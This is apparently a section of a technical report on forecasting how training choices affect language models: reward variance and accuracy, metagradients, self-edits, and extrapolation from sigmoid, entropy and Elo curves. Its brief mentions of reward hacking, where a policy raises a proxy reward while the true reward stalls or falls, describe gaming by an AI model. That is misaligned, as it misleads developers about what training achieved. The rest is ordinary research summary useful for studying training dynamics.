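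The result shows how time scales with variance, but it isn't useful for forecasting the number of steps. K is divided by the square of the maximum answer length, which is about 260,000 for answers of 512 tokens, so the minimum time can be far below the real time. The bound also works in only one direction, because high variance doesn't guarantee better performance on hard tasks. Rewarding the template strategy with 1 and the other two with 0 gives a variance of 0.21, far higher than either reward in the example, but its covariance with hard-task success is −0.09.

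A tabular policy can provably learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, for example one that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same reward. Another reward model could give a high reward to one good answer and nearly equal low rewards to the rest, ranked in the wrong order. With a thousand possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2 per cent, but the policy would still learn from it within a time roughly proportional to one over the good answer's starting probability.

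At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. If a developer instead leaves the policy unchanged, samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only accuracy matters, because the choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers.

### What the experiments found

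Razin and colleagues tested the theory on language models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, and used their largest model, with 8 billion, only as a reward model. The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B with prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. In place of human preferences, they used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth.

They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the collection. They made a sixth from the ground truth by multiplying its rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct. Once all the rewards were on a common overall scale, the sixth model had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Those five correctly ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own answers.

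Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models outperformed direct training on the ground truth. In longer training, the gains from these imperfect rewards levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could reverse them.

The researchers then correlated properties of the reward models with the gains after one epoch. In the last column below, they averaged variance with accuracy:

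| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in ground truth | Variance plus accuracy, and gain in ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Variance is a good predictor of how fast a policy improves on the reward it is trained on. It is a much less reliable predictor of improvement on the reward people actually want to increase, because that improvement also depends on how closely the two rewards move together, as the covariance formula suggests. The third experiment was a harder test, since its five trained reward models had almost the same variance. All these correlations are rough because each experiment used so few reward models.

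The main experiment used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, and this would cancel the factor of 0.001 almost exactly, so training with the sixth reward model should be about as fast as training with the ground truth. The experiment is good evidence that the distance between rewards matters under RLOO, but it does not show that it matters under GRPO.

In preliminary experiments with RLOO, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling rewards did not change the trends. A gradient estimated from a few sampled answers contains noise, and multiplying every reward by a large number increases that noise along with the signal.

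A 2026 test by Shang and colleagues shows that it is still hard to choose a reward model in advance. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and tested a revised measure of reward model accuracy. This measure does not count a ranking error if all the worse answers still get less than the policy's average reward, because training will generally make those answers rarer. The revised measure usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

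### Why the best reward depends on the policy

Suppose a reward assigns 1 to answer A and −1 to every other answer. A policy that gives answer A 20 per cent of the time has a reward variance of 0.64. If another policy is equally good on average but gives answer A once in a million attempts, its variance is 0.000004, and the minimum training time in the tabular bound is 400 times longer. A reward that favours a different good answer, B, could suit the second policy but be nearly useless for the first. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no ranking of reward models holds for every starting policy.

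To see whether this happens in practice, they trained several language models with four public reward models. The table shows the average gain in ground-truth reward for the three smallest:

| Reward model | Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
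| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Of the four reward models, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best for one version of Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest gains in its own reward. But it was also the least accurate, and the ground-truth reward improved much less.

The pattern was weaker in the other experiments. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the highest average gain for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated the smaller experiments with GRPO, the four results for the fine-tuned Llama were too close to rank. The theorem shows that the best reward can depend on the policy, but these results don't establish how often a developer would lose much by using the same reward for several policies. Measuring variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers takes little compute compared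 with a training run, so it is worth doing before choosing a reward.

### How far the assumptions hold

The mathematics above mostly assumes exact gradients, which take every possible answer into account at each update. Real runs estimate the gradient from a sample, and Razin and colleagues drew only two answers per prompt. A good answer that never appears in the sample contributes nothing to the update, however high its reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that, after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in a prompt's estimated update is inversely proportional to its reward variance. Prompts whose answers get almost identical rewards therefore have especially noisy updates, and forecasts based on exact gradients are least reliable for them.

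Giving each answer its own parameters is a bigger simplification. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, shows that if every prompt has its own independent table of answers, the success rate on each prompt rises in proportion to its reward variance and never falls, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. When a real run raises pass@1 but lowers pass@16, the cause must be something outside this model, and parameters shared between prompts are an obvious candidate.

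Shang and colleagues relax the assumption for answers to a single prompt by giving each answer a list of features. The change in one answer's score then depends on all the others:

change in score of y = Σ p(z) × A(z) × similarity of z and y

In the coding example, reinforcing "write code and patch it" would also raise the score of "plan, write and test" if the two had similar features. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer need not block the best one when their features are similar, but can block it permanently when their features point in opposite directions. Accounting for similarity makes the model more realistic, though it still uses exact gradients and leaves out interactions between prompts.

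The remaining assumption is that the list of strategies, and the success rate of each on a fixed set of tasks, never change. A strategy with zero probability stays at zero, so the exponential model cannot represent the discovery of a new one. It also leaves out improvement within a strategy. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact equation with a term for this, which evolutionary biologists know as the Price equation:

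change in C = Cov(w, c) + average of [ w × change in c ]

w is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and the covariance and the average both use the old probabilities. In the coding example, training with the original reward to t = 1 raises the success rate by 0.020 through the first term. If the same training raised the template strategy's own success rate from 0.05 to 0.08, the second term would add another 0.020. Replacing the test tasks with harder ones would also change c, even if the policy stayed the same.

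Unlike the exponential model, this equation does not assume any particular training method. Soubki and colleagues tested it on small language models trained with GRPO-style methods. In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, learned to ignore them. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

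A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during training on arithmetic word problems. The researchers froze the layers that produced these features, which removed the second term. Estimated and measured changes between checkpoints had a correlation of 0.98 and a fitted slope of 1.02.

These results confirm the accounting, but they are not forecasts, because w can be calculated only from the updated model. Soubki and colleagues say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the policy and the measured traits evolve. The exponential model supplies one such assumption by setting w from the reward, with the errors described above. In the second experiment, a feature's initial correlation with the reward generally predicted whether the feature would strengthen or weaken. But the features levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's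 accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

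## Trace an early choice through later training

The strategy model forecasts one stretch of training under one reward, but later updates can shrink, enlarge or reverse the effect of an early choice. To measure that effect at the end of training, a developer can repeat the training with the choice changed or calculate a derivative through the whole run.

Repeating the training is the simpler method and works for any choice and any outcome, but each additional choice needs another run. Measuring the separate effect of every example in a fine-tuning set of 270,000 would take 270,000 runs.

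The developer also has to decide what to hold fixed. Biderman and colleagues distinguish reshuffling the data and retraining from repeating the actual run with one thing changed. Reshuffling measures the choice's average effect, which is the definition used earlier, while repeating the run measures its effect on one particular model.

### What a metagradient measures

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metagradient for the derivative of a final result with respect to a training choice. The choice must be a number that can change gradually, such as the step size or the weight on a training example. Weights on examples are part of the training objective, because training reduces the weighted sum of the errors. The final result must also be differentiable, so it could be the prediction error on a set of correct programs but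 not a count of tests passed.

For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, that starts at 0. The first update uses an example with weight z and moves θ 0.1z of the way from 0 to 1, so θ = 0.1z. Nine later updates on other data each move θ a tenth of the way back towards 0, leaving it at 0.1z × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039z. The metagradient is therefore about 0.039. It would have been 0.1 if the weighted example had come last.

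For a real model, the same calculation adds up the effects at every step:

metagradient = sum over steps of [ effect of the state at that step on the final result × direct effect of the choice on that state ]

The state consists of the parameters and any running averages that the training method keeps. The calculation starts at the end of the run and works backwards, because each state's effect on the result depends on the next state's effect. A single backward pass gives the metagradient for every choice.

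### Rebuild the run instead of storing it

Working backwards requires the state at every step. For a model with 2 billion parameters and two running averages for each, one state takes about 24 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so storing the states for 1,024 steps would take about 25 terabytes.

Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and rebuilds the others by rerunning parts of training. For a run of 1,024 steps, it could save every 32nd state. It would then return to the last saved state, rerun the final 32 steps while keeping all their states, work backwards through them, delete them and move to the previous 32. This stores at most about 64 states at once and takes about three times as many training steps as the original run. Repeatedly splitting the run in two, instead of into 32 parts, reduces storage to about 20 states but takes 11 times as many steps as the original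 run.

The rebuilt states must match the originals, so the order of the data and all other randomness have to stay the same. Calculating the derivative also requires a backward pass through each step's own backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations. *GUILD* (2026) applies the method to robots that learn from demonstrations, to estimate how each demonstration affects the robot's final performance.

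### Make training smooth

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the metagradients were infinite and most were of little use. A long run could produce infinite values by compounding a small change. If each step enlarged the change by 10 per cent, 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 10⁴¹, which is more than 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Even a finite metagradient is unhelpful if it holds only for a tiny change and then switches direction.

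The researchers therefore devised a smoothness test that requires three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second adds a small random change, and the third doubles that change. If a parameter rises between the first run and the second, it should rise again between the second and the third. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how often the directions agree, giving more weight to parameters that move further.

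On a small image classifier, the standard training procedures were not smooth. Widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output all made them smoother, with a small loss of accuracy. The developer therefore traces a modified procedure and has to assume that the result carries over to the original.

Researchers tested this assumption by using metagradients to alter 2.5 per cent of the classifier's training images in a way meant to lower its accuracy as much as possible. Accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent under the smooth procedure. The same images cut accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent under a standard procedure, so most of the effect carried over.

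### How well the method works

Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to improve training by selecting data. In a competition to select data for a model that matches images with text, their gain over training on random data was about twice the previous leader's. They then selected fine-tuning examples for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Its score on a set of reasoning tasks rose from 35.2 per cent with all the data to 36.7 per cent with the selected data, and its score on a general knowledge test rose from 41.2 to 42.5 per cent. These gains are modest, and there were signs of overfitting, since the method adjusted 270,679 counts to suit only a handful of target examples.

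These results show that metagradients point in a useful direction, but a forecast also needs to get the size of each effect right. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) removed random parts of the training data, retrained 300 models and compared the actual changes in error with those predicted from metagradients. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 short pieces of text, the rank correlation was 0.995. For an image classifier trained from scratch, it was 0.91 after removing 1 per cent of the data and 0.78 after removing 5 per cent. A metagradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it becomes less reliable as the change grows. Rank correlation also measures only whether the predicted changes are in the right order, not whether their sizes are correct.

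Each prediction needs its own replay. Chen and colleagues tried to save compute by using 100 replays for 500 predictions, but the correlation for the language model fell to 0.55. Needing a replay per prediction matters less when forecasting a benchmark average, because one replay can trace the average of any number of questions.

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation needed for larger models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned weights for 155,577 human preference judgements to train a reward model for science, mathematics and coding. The reward model's error on unseen comparisons fell from 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, to 0.557. In another experiment, they learned the weights on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and reused them unchanged on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The weights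 helped at every size, and the larger models needed no metagradients.

To save more compute, Driss and colleagues split each run into as many as 20 segments and differentiated through one segment at a time. Performance dropped significantly when the segments were only one or a few steps long.

### Why short horizons mislead

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, had explained why a choice that looks good after a few steps can be bad for the whole run. They studied a simple loss that rises as each parameter moves away from its best value. Curvature, h, measures how steeply it rises. Each update has step size α and uses noisy data, with noise variance σ². In each direction, one update has these effects:

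average error → (1 − αh) × average error

variance → (1 − αh)² × variance + (αhσ)²

Here "error" means the parameter's distance from its best value. The variance eventually settles at αhσ² ÷ (2 − αh).

Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and another 0.01. In the steep direction, a step size of 1 leaves a variance of σ², while a step size of 0.1 leaves 0.1σ² ÷ 1.9, or about 5 per cent as much. The small step therefore looks better at first. In the shallow direction, the small step removes 0.1 per cent of the average error with each update, so 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) remains after 1,000 updates. The large step removes 1 per cent with each update and leaves 0.004 per cent after the same number.

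The table shows the total loss above its minimum if σ² is 1 and the parameters start at distances of 1 in the steep direction and 10 in the shallow one. Both runs start with an excess loss of 1.

| Training so far | Small step (0.1) | Large step (1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 100 updates | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 updates | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 updates, then 50 more with a step of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

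The small-step run has the lower loss at each of the first three checks. But most of the large-step run's loss is noise that 50 small updates can remove, while the small-step run's remaining error would take thousands of small updates to remove. Anyone who plans to continue training would therefore choose the wrong checkpoint by comparing current losses. A score taken after supervised fine-tuning can be misleading in a similar way.

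The bias in this model appears only when training is noisy and the curvature differs between directions. Otherwise, the best choice for the next step is also the best for the whole run. Wu and colleagues describe most neural network training as meeting both conditions. When they tuned learning rates automatically to minimise the loss after 100 steps, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

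The experiments are old and concern learning rates, but Driss and colleagues' result with very short segments fits the same pattern. A trace should therefore continue to the point where the developer wants the capability, including any final period with smaller steps.

### Reward performance after an update

If a model will keep learning after training, developers can use its performance after an update as the training objective. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues did this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) with SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training text.

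The inner update begins with a passage of factual text. The model writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications, and supervised fine-tuning on that list produces an updated copy of the model. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward:

reward for a self-edit = score of the model after fine-tuning on that self-edit

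For the outer update, the researchers sampled five self-edits for each of 50 passages, kept the one that produced the greatest improvement, and fine-tuned the original model to write more like those they kept. They did this twice. They also tried GRPO, but training was unstable. SEAL reruns the inner update for every candidate and doesn't differentiate through it.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after learning from one passage at a time or from 200 together:

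| Text used for the inner update | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before outer training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Self-edits after outer training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model could already write useful self-edits before the outer training. The outer training added 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for 200 passages together. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose how to transform the examples and which training settings to use. Outer training raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20 to 72.5 per cent, but the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a good update could solve them.

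Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, so evaluating a round of 250 one after another would take two to three hours. The rewards also go out of date as the model changes, so each round needs new evaluations. If each inner update took a day, the same two rounds would need 500 days of computing on the same hardware.

The reward covered only the passage the model was learning. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Higher scores after one update therefore don't show that a model will keep improving over many updates. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising drops in performance on earlier tasks, so that the objective accounts for forgetting.

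SEAL also improves a narrower skill than learning in general. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but that SEAL and the paper's own experiments limit self-edits to training data and settings for a fixed update method.

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses metagradients to avoid a separate training run for every reward. One model writes a batch of training texts, a second model trains on them, and the metagradient rewards each text according to its effect on the result. In one test, the texts had to leave a small picture of the number 67 in the second model's parameters after 96 training steps. Only tracing all 96 steps produced a perfect picture, and it took two attempts. The researchers used the small model GPT-2 for such tests and traced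 only one step on their larger model because of limited compute.

Differentiating through the inner update has worked at a larger scale when the update is short. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that keeps training on a document as it reads. Ordinary pretraining reduces the error of the starting parameters, W₀, on every token. Their objective reduces the error on each token after the updates from the text before it:

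ordinary objective = average of loss on token t with W₀

new objective = average of loss on token t with Wₜ₋₁

In a small test, models trained on each objective received the same updates while reading. The model trained on the ordinary objective did only slightly better than one that made no updates, while the model trained on the new objective did almost as well as one with full access to the earlier text. This is good evidence that an objective can change how much a model gains from later training.

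The largest version had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. On documents of 128,000 tokens, it had lower prediction error than a standard model with full access to the text and ran 2.7 times as fast. To keep training stable, the researchers grouped about 1,000 tokens into each update and changed only some layers in the last quarter of the network. They also added layers that stay fixed during reading to protect knowledge from pretraining.

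But the lower prediction error did not improve recall of details. The model retrieved a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the standard model. A similar model that could see only the most recent 8,000 tokens, and was not updated while reading, also scored 5 per cent.

*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) applies the same idea to question answering. A plain update on a document mainly helps a model reproduce the document's wording, so the method trains the starting parameters and step sizes to make that update useful for answering questions.

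### When tracing is worth the cost

For a choice between two rewards, such as full or partial credit for code, rerunning training is usually better than using metagradients. Five runs with each reward, using different random seeds, would estimate the average effect of the full switch, even if training isn't smooth. These runs can also be done in parallel, whereas each round of improvement with metagradients depends on the one before. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method when there are only a few settings, which developers can search directly. Metagradients are more useful for thousands of small choices, such as weights on training examples.

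Either method is practical when the later stage is short or the model is small. Engstrom and colleagues traced models with up to 2 billion parameters. Tandon and colleagues reached 3 billion, but with only about 128 inner updates per document. Tracing the pretraining of the K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model would take several times as much compute as the pretraining did. The developer of such a model would have to trace a smaller one and assume that the effect carries over, or run a short test of the next stage, which takes less compute but again limits the measurement to a short horizon.

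Tracing is harder still in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training data. The traced runs described here all used supervised training, where changing the parameters doesn't change the examples. Under GRPO, a small early change can alter the policy's answers and therefore its rewards. A replay that keeps the original answers leaves out this effect. Rerunning the training includes it, but requires enough seeds to separate it from chance.

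Both methods also depend on what the developer assumes about later training. If a better early checkpoint would lead the team to choose harder problems or stop sooner, a trace that holds the later stage fixed gives the wrong answer. The developer can account for this by rerunning the later stage as the team would run it. Across model generations, there is usually no continuous run to differentiate through, because the next model starts from new parameters.

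## Extrapolate a training run from its early part

Tracing or repeating a long run takes at least as much compute as the run itself. Fitting a curve to the run's early scores and extending it to forecast the rest takes less compute and needs no model of the individual updates. However, this assumes that whatever shaped the early scores will also shape the later ones.

### Fit a curve to the scores

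Khatri and colleagues worked out a procedure for doing this in reinforcement learning, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU hours. They describe each run with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B]

C is the compute used so far, R(C) is the average success rate at that point, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. The other three numbers come from the fit:

- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run approaches as compute grows.
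- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness. A larger B packs the gain into a narrower range of compute around the midpoint.

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the formula gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

The researchers held out 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the policy answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the average success rate became one data point. They discarded the first 1,500 GPU hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because scores rise quickly in that period and less stable runs often stray from the curve then. They then tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 with a range of midpoints, found the best steepness for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared errors. To check a forecast, they usually fitted the curve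 to the first half of the planned run, extended it, and continued training.

The largest check was a training run of 100,000 GPU hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, did much worse, predicting from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem.

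This is a good result, but by the fitted values the run had already made 93 per cent of its total gain at 50,000 hours and 98 per cent at 100,000. Recognising that a run is about to level off is easier than forecasting its ceiling from the first few thousand hours.

### When the slower recipe wins

A fitted curve is most useful for choosing between recipes, the combinations of settings and methods that developers train with. In an invented example, two recipes start from a success rate of 0.20. Recipe P has a ceiling of 0.50, a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU hours. Recipe Q has a ceiling of 0.61, a steepness of 1.5 and a midpoint of 5,000 GPU hours.

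| GPU hours | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A developer who compared scores at 2,000 or 4,000 hours would choose P, but P leads only until about 8,650 hours and is the wrong choice for a longer run.

Fitting a curve to each recipe could reveal this, but not from the first 2,000 hours alone. Well before the midpoint, the formula is close to R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C ÷ C_mid)^B, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives nearly the same scores. For example, a recipe with a ceiling of 0.80 and a midpoint of 6,445 hours would stay within 0.01 of Q for the first 2,000 hours, but at 50,000 hours it would reach 0.77, compared with 0.60 for Q. When Khatri and colleagues checked their final recipe and their largest run, they fitted data extending to more than three times the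 midpoint. A forecaster who has to decide earlier should report the range of ceilings that fit the data about equally well.

The curves of real training recipes also cross. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.645, but the midpoint moved from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU hours. At 10,000 hours, the run with shorter answers had made 93 per cent of its total gain, and the run with longer answers only 44 per cent. Runs with larger batches also improved more slowly at first and ended higher.

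The ceiling also depended on model size and on the loss function, which determines how an advantage changes the probability of each token. Other choices, such as how the training software averages over tokens and answers and whether it divides advantages by their standard deviation, mostly affected speed. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

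Numerical precision can also move the ceiling. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the final layer's arithmetic in 32-bit numbers reduces the mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues made this change to an early recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But when they reversed single changes in their finished recipe, including this one, none shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling by more than the margin of error. Whether a choice affects speed or the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, and a developer can't assume that the 0.09 gain will carry over to another recipe.

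To compare two training objectives this way, the developer needs to measure both on the same scale. If one objective gives only full credit on coding problems and the other also gives partial credit, the scale could be the share of held-out programs that pass every test. Khatri and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong and left graded rewards to future work, so the developer would have to check that the sigmoid still fits when the reward includes partial credit.

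### What a smooth curve misses

A smooth curve cannot forecast a breakdown. The early recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU hours, when more than 10 per cent of answers were reaching the length limit. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching this percentage as a warning sign. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a more sudden failure, in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required format. Because nearly every answer then failed, most groups had identical rewards and provided little training signal for the policy to recover.

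The forecast also applies only to problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on other benchmarks stagnate while the held-out score was still rising. A developer who cares about those benchmarks should plot their scores separately.

### Forecast from entropy

Another approach uses the policy's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about its next token. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens split it equally. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, without intervening to keep entropy up. Entropy fell sharply while success rates rose. On average, 73 per cent of the fall and 76 per cent of the gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

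They found that one formula fitted every run closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the success rate, H is the average entropy on the training problems, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. As H approaches 0, exp(H) approaches 1, so the implied ceiling on R is b − a. If the success rate is 0.30 when entropy is 0.60, and 0.42 when entropy has fallen to 0.30, then a is about 0.25, b is about 0.76, and the ceiling is about 0.51.

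Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps for a family of Qwen2.5 models and predicted success rates over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, gave the same curve for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the researchers concluded that the coefficients a and b reflect the model and its training data. The formula doesn't include compute, so forecasting the score at a given step also requires predicting the entropy at that step.

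Entropy usually falls because training mostly reinforces answers the policy already gives often. If a policy gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, its entropy is 0.33. Raising the common answer to 95 per cent lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the rare one to 20 per cent increases it to 0.50. Cui and colleagues show that, for a tabular policy, the change in entropy depends on the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. This covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs.

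They used this result to keep entropy higher, by limiting the updates from the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives results for one version of the method. After entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under this version stayed more than 10 times as high. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.2 per cent on seven mathematics tests, against 45.8 per cent with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6 per cent against 38.6.

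With a and b fixed, the formula predicts a lower score at higher entropy, so the intervention must have changed the relation, which is the problem Lucas described. The ceiling of b − a applies to training that lets entropy fall, and Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal.

Later experiments control entropy more precisely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, set a target range for each stage of training. If entropy falls below the range, their method leaves answers with positive advantages out of the update, and if entropy rises above it, the method leaves out those with negative advantages. They compared this with ordinary GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model:

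| Training samples | MATH-500, GRPO | MATH-500, controlled entropy | AIME 2025, GRPO | AIME 2025, controlled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 400,000 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The figures are average percentages of correct answers on two mathematics tests. GRPO leveled off after 100,000 samples because of the training recipe, but a forecaster could easily have concluded that the model had little left to gain from these problems. Holding entropy constant eventually made training unstable, and Li and colleagues got the best results by gradually lowering the entropy target. *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* also recommends keeping entropy stable early in training and reducing it later.

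Falling entropy doesn't cause the improvement either. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being more certain, whether or not their answers were correct. For most base models, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes to below where it started. They attribute the early rise mainly to better instruction-following, with little improvement in reasoning.

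Entropy is also a poor basis for comparing recipes. Khatri and colleagues found that a small-batch run and a large-batch run had almost identical entropy at each step, but the large-batch run did much better on other tests. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy close to zero early on and still scored 71 per cent on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Ranking the methods by entropy also gave a different order from ranking them by final score. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that loosening the limit on updates keeps entropy from collapsing but doesn't prevent a later stall.

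For a single run with a fixed recipe, the formula can still give a quick second forecast to compare with the sigmoid's. It needs refitting whenever the recipe changes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists three things that affect how entropy changes during training: the limit on updates, the use of answers from older versions of the policy, and the variety of the training problems.

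### Extrapolate from small runs to large ones

Developers may also want to forecast a large run from much smaller ones before starting it. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this for two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained small neural networks from scratch to play the games, so the results may not carry over to language models, which start reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge.

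They first searched for the best batch size, learning rate and model size at each of several small compute budgets, and fitted formulas to predict the best choices for larger budgets. They then predicted performance, which is usually measured by average return, the total reward an agent collects in a game. But average return depends on how the game's designers assigned points, and it can jump when an agent discovers a new part of the game, so steady learning can produce an uneven curve.

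Zheng and colleagues instead used Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Every agent played the same 1,024 versions of a game. In each version, an agent beat every agent with a lower return, and a tie counted as half a win. They converted the win rates into ratings and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero. Elo ignores the size of a win, so one large bonus cannot dominate the curve. The best rating at each compute budget rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

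They fitted these lines to budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and tested them on larger ones:

| Game and compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10 times the largest fitted budget | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax, 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Starpilot, 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the compute, both Elo forecasts were too high by about 80 points. The agents reached the level the line predicted for a little under half their compute. An 80-point error shifts the expected win rate between two equal agents from 50 to about 61 per cent, and a 40-point error shifts it to about 56. Average return extrapolated much less well in both games, and in Craftax a straight line didn't fit even the small runs.

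An Elo score also shows only how an agent ranks against the other agents in the comparison. A developer can't tell from a forecast of 2,267 which tasks the agent will complete without relating the rating to a direct measure of task completion.

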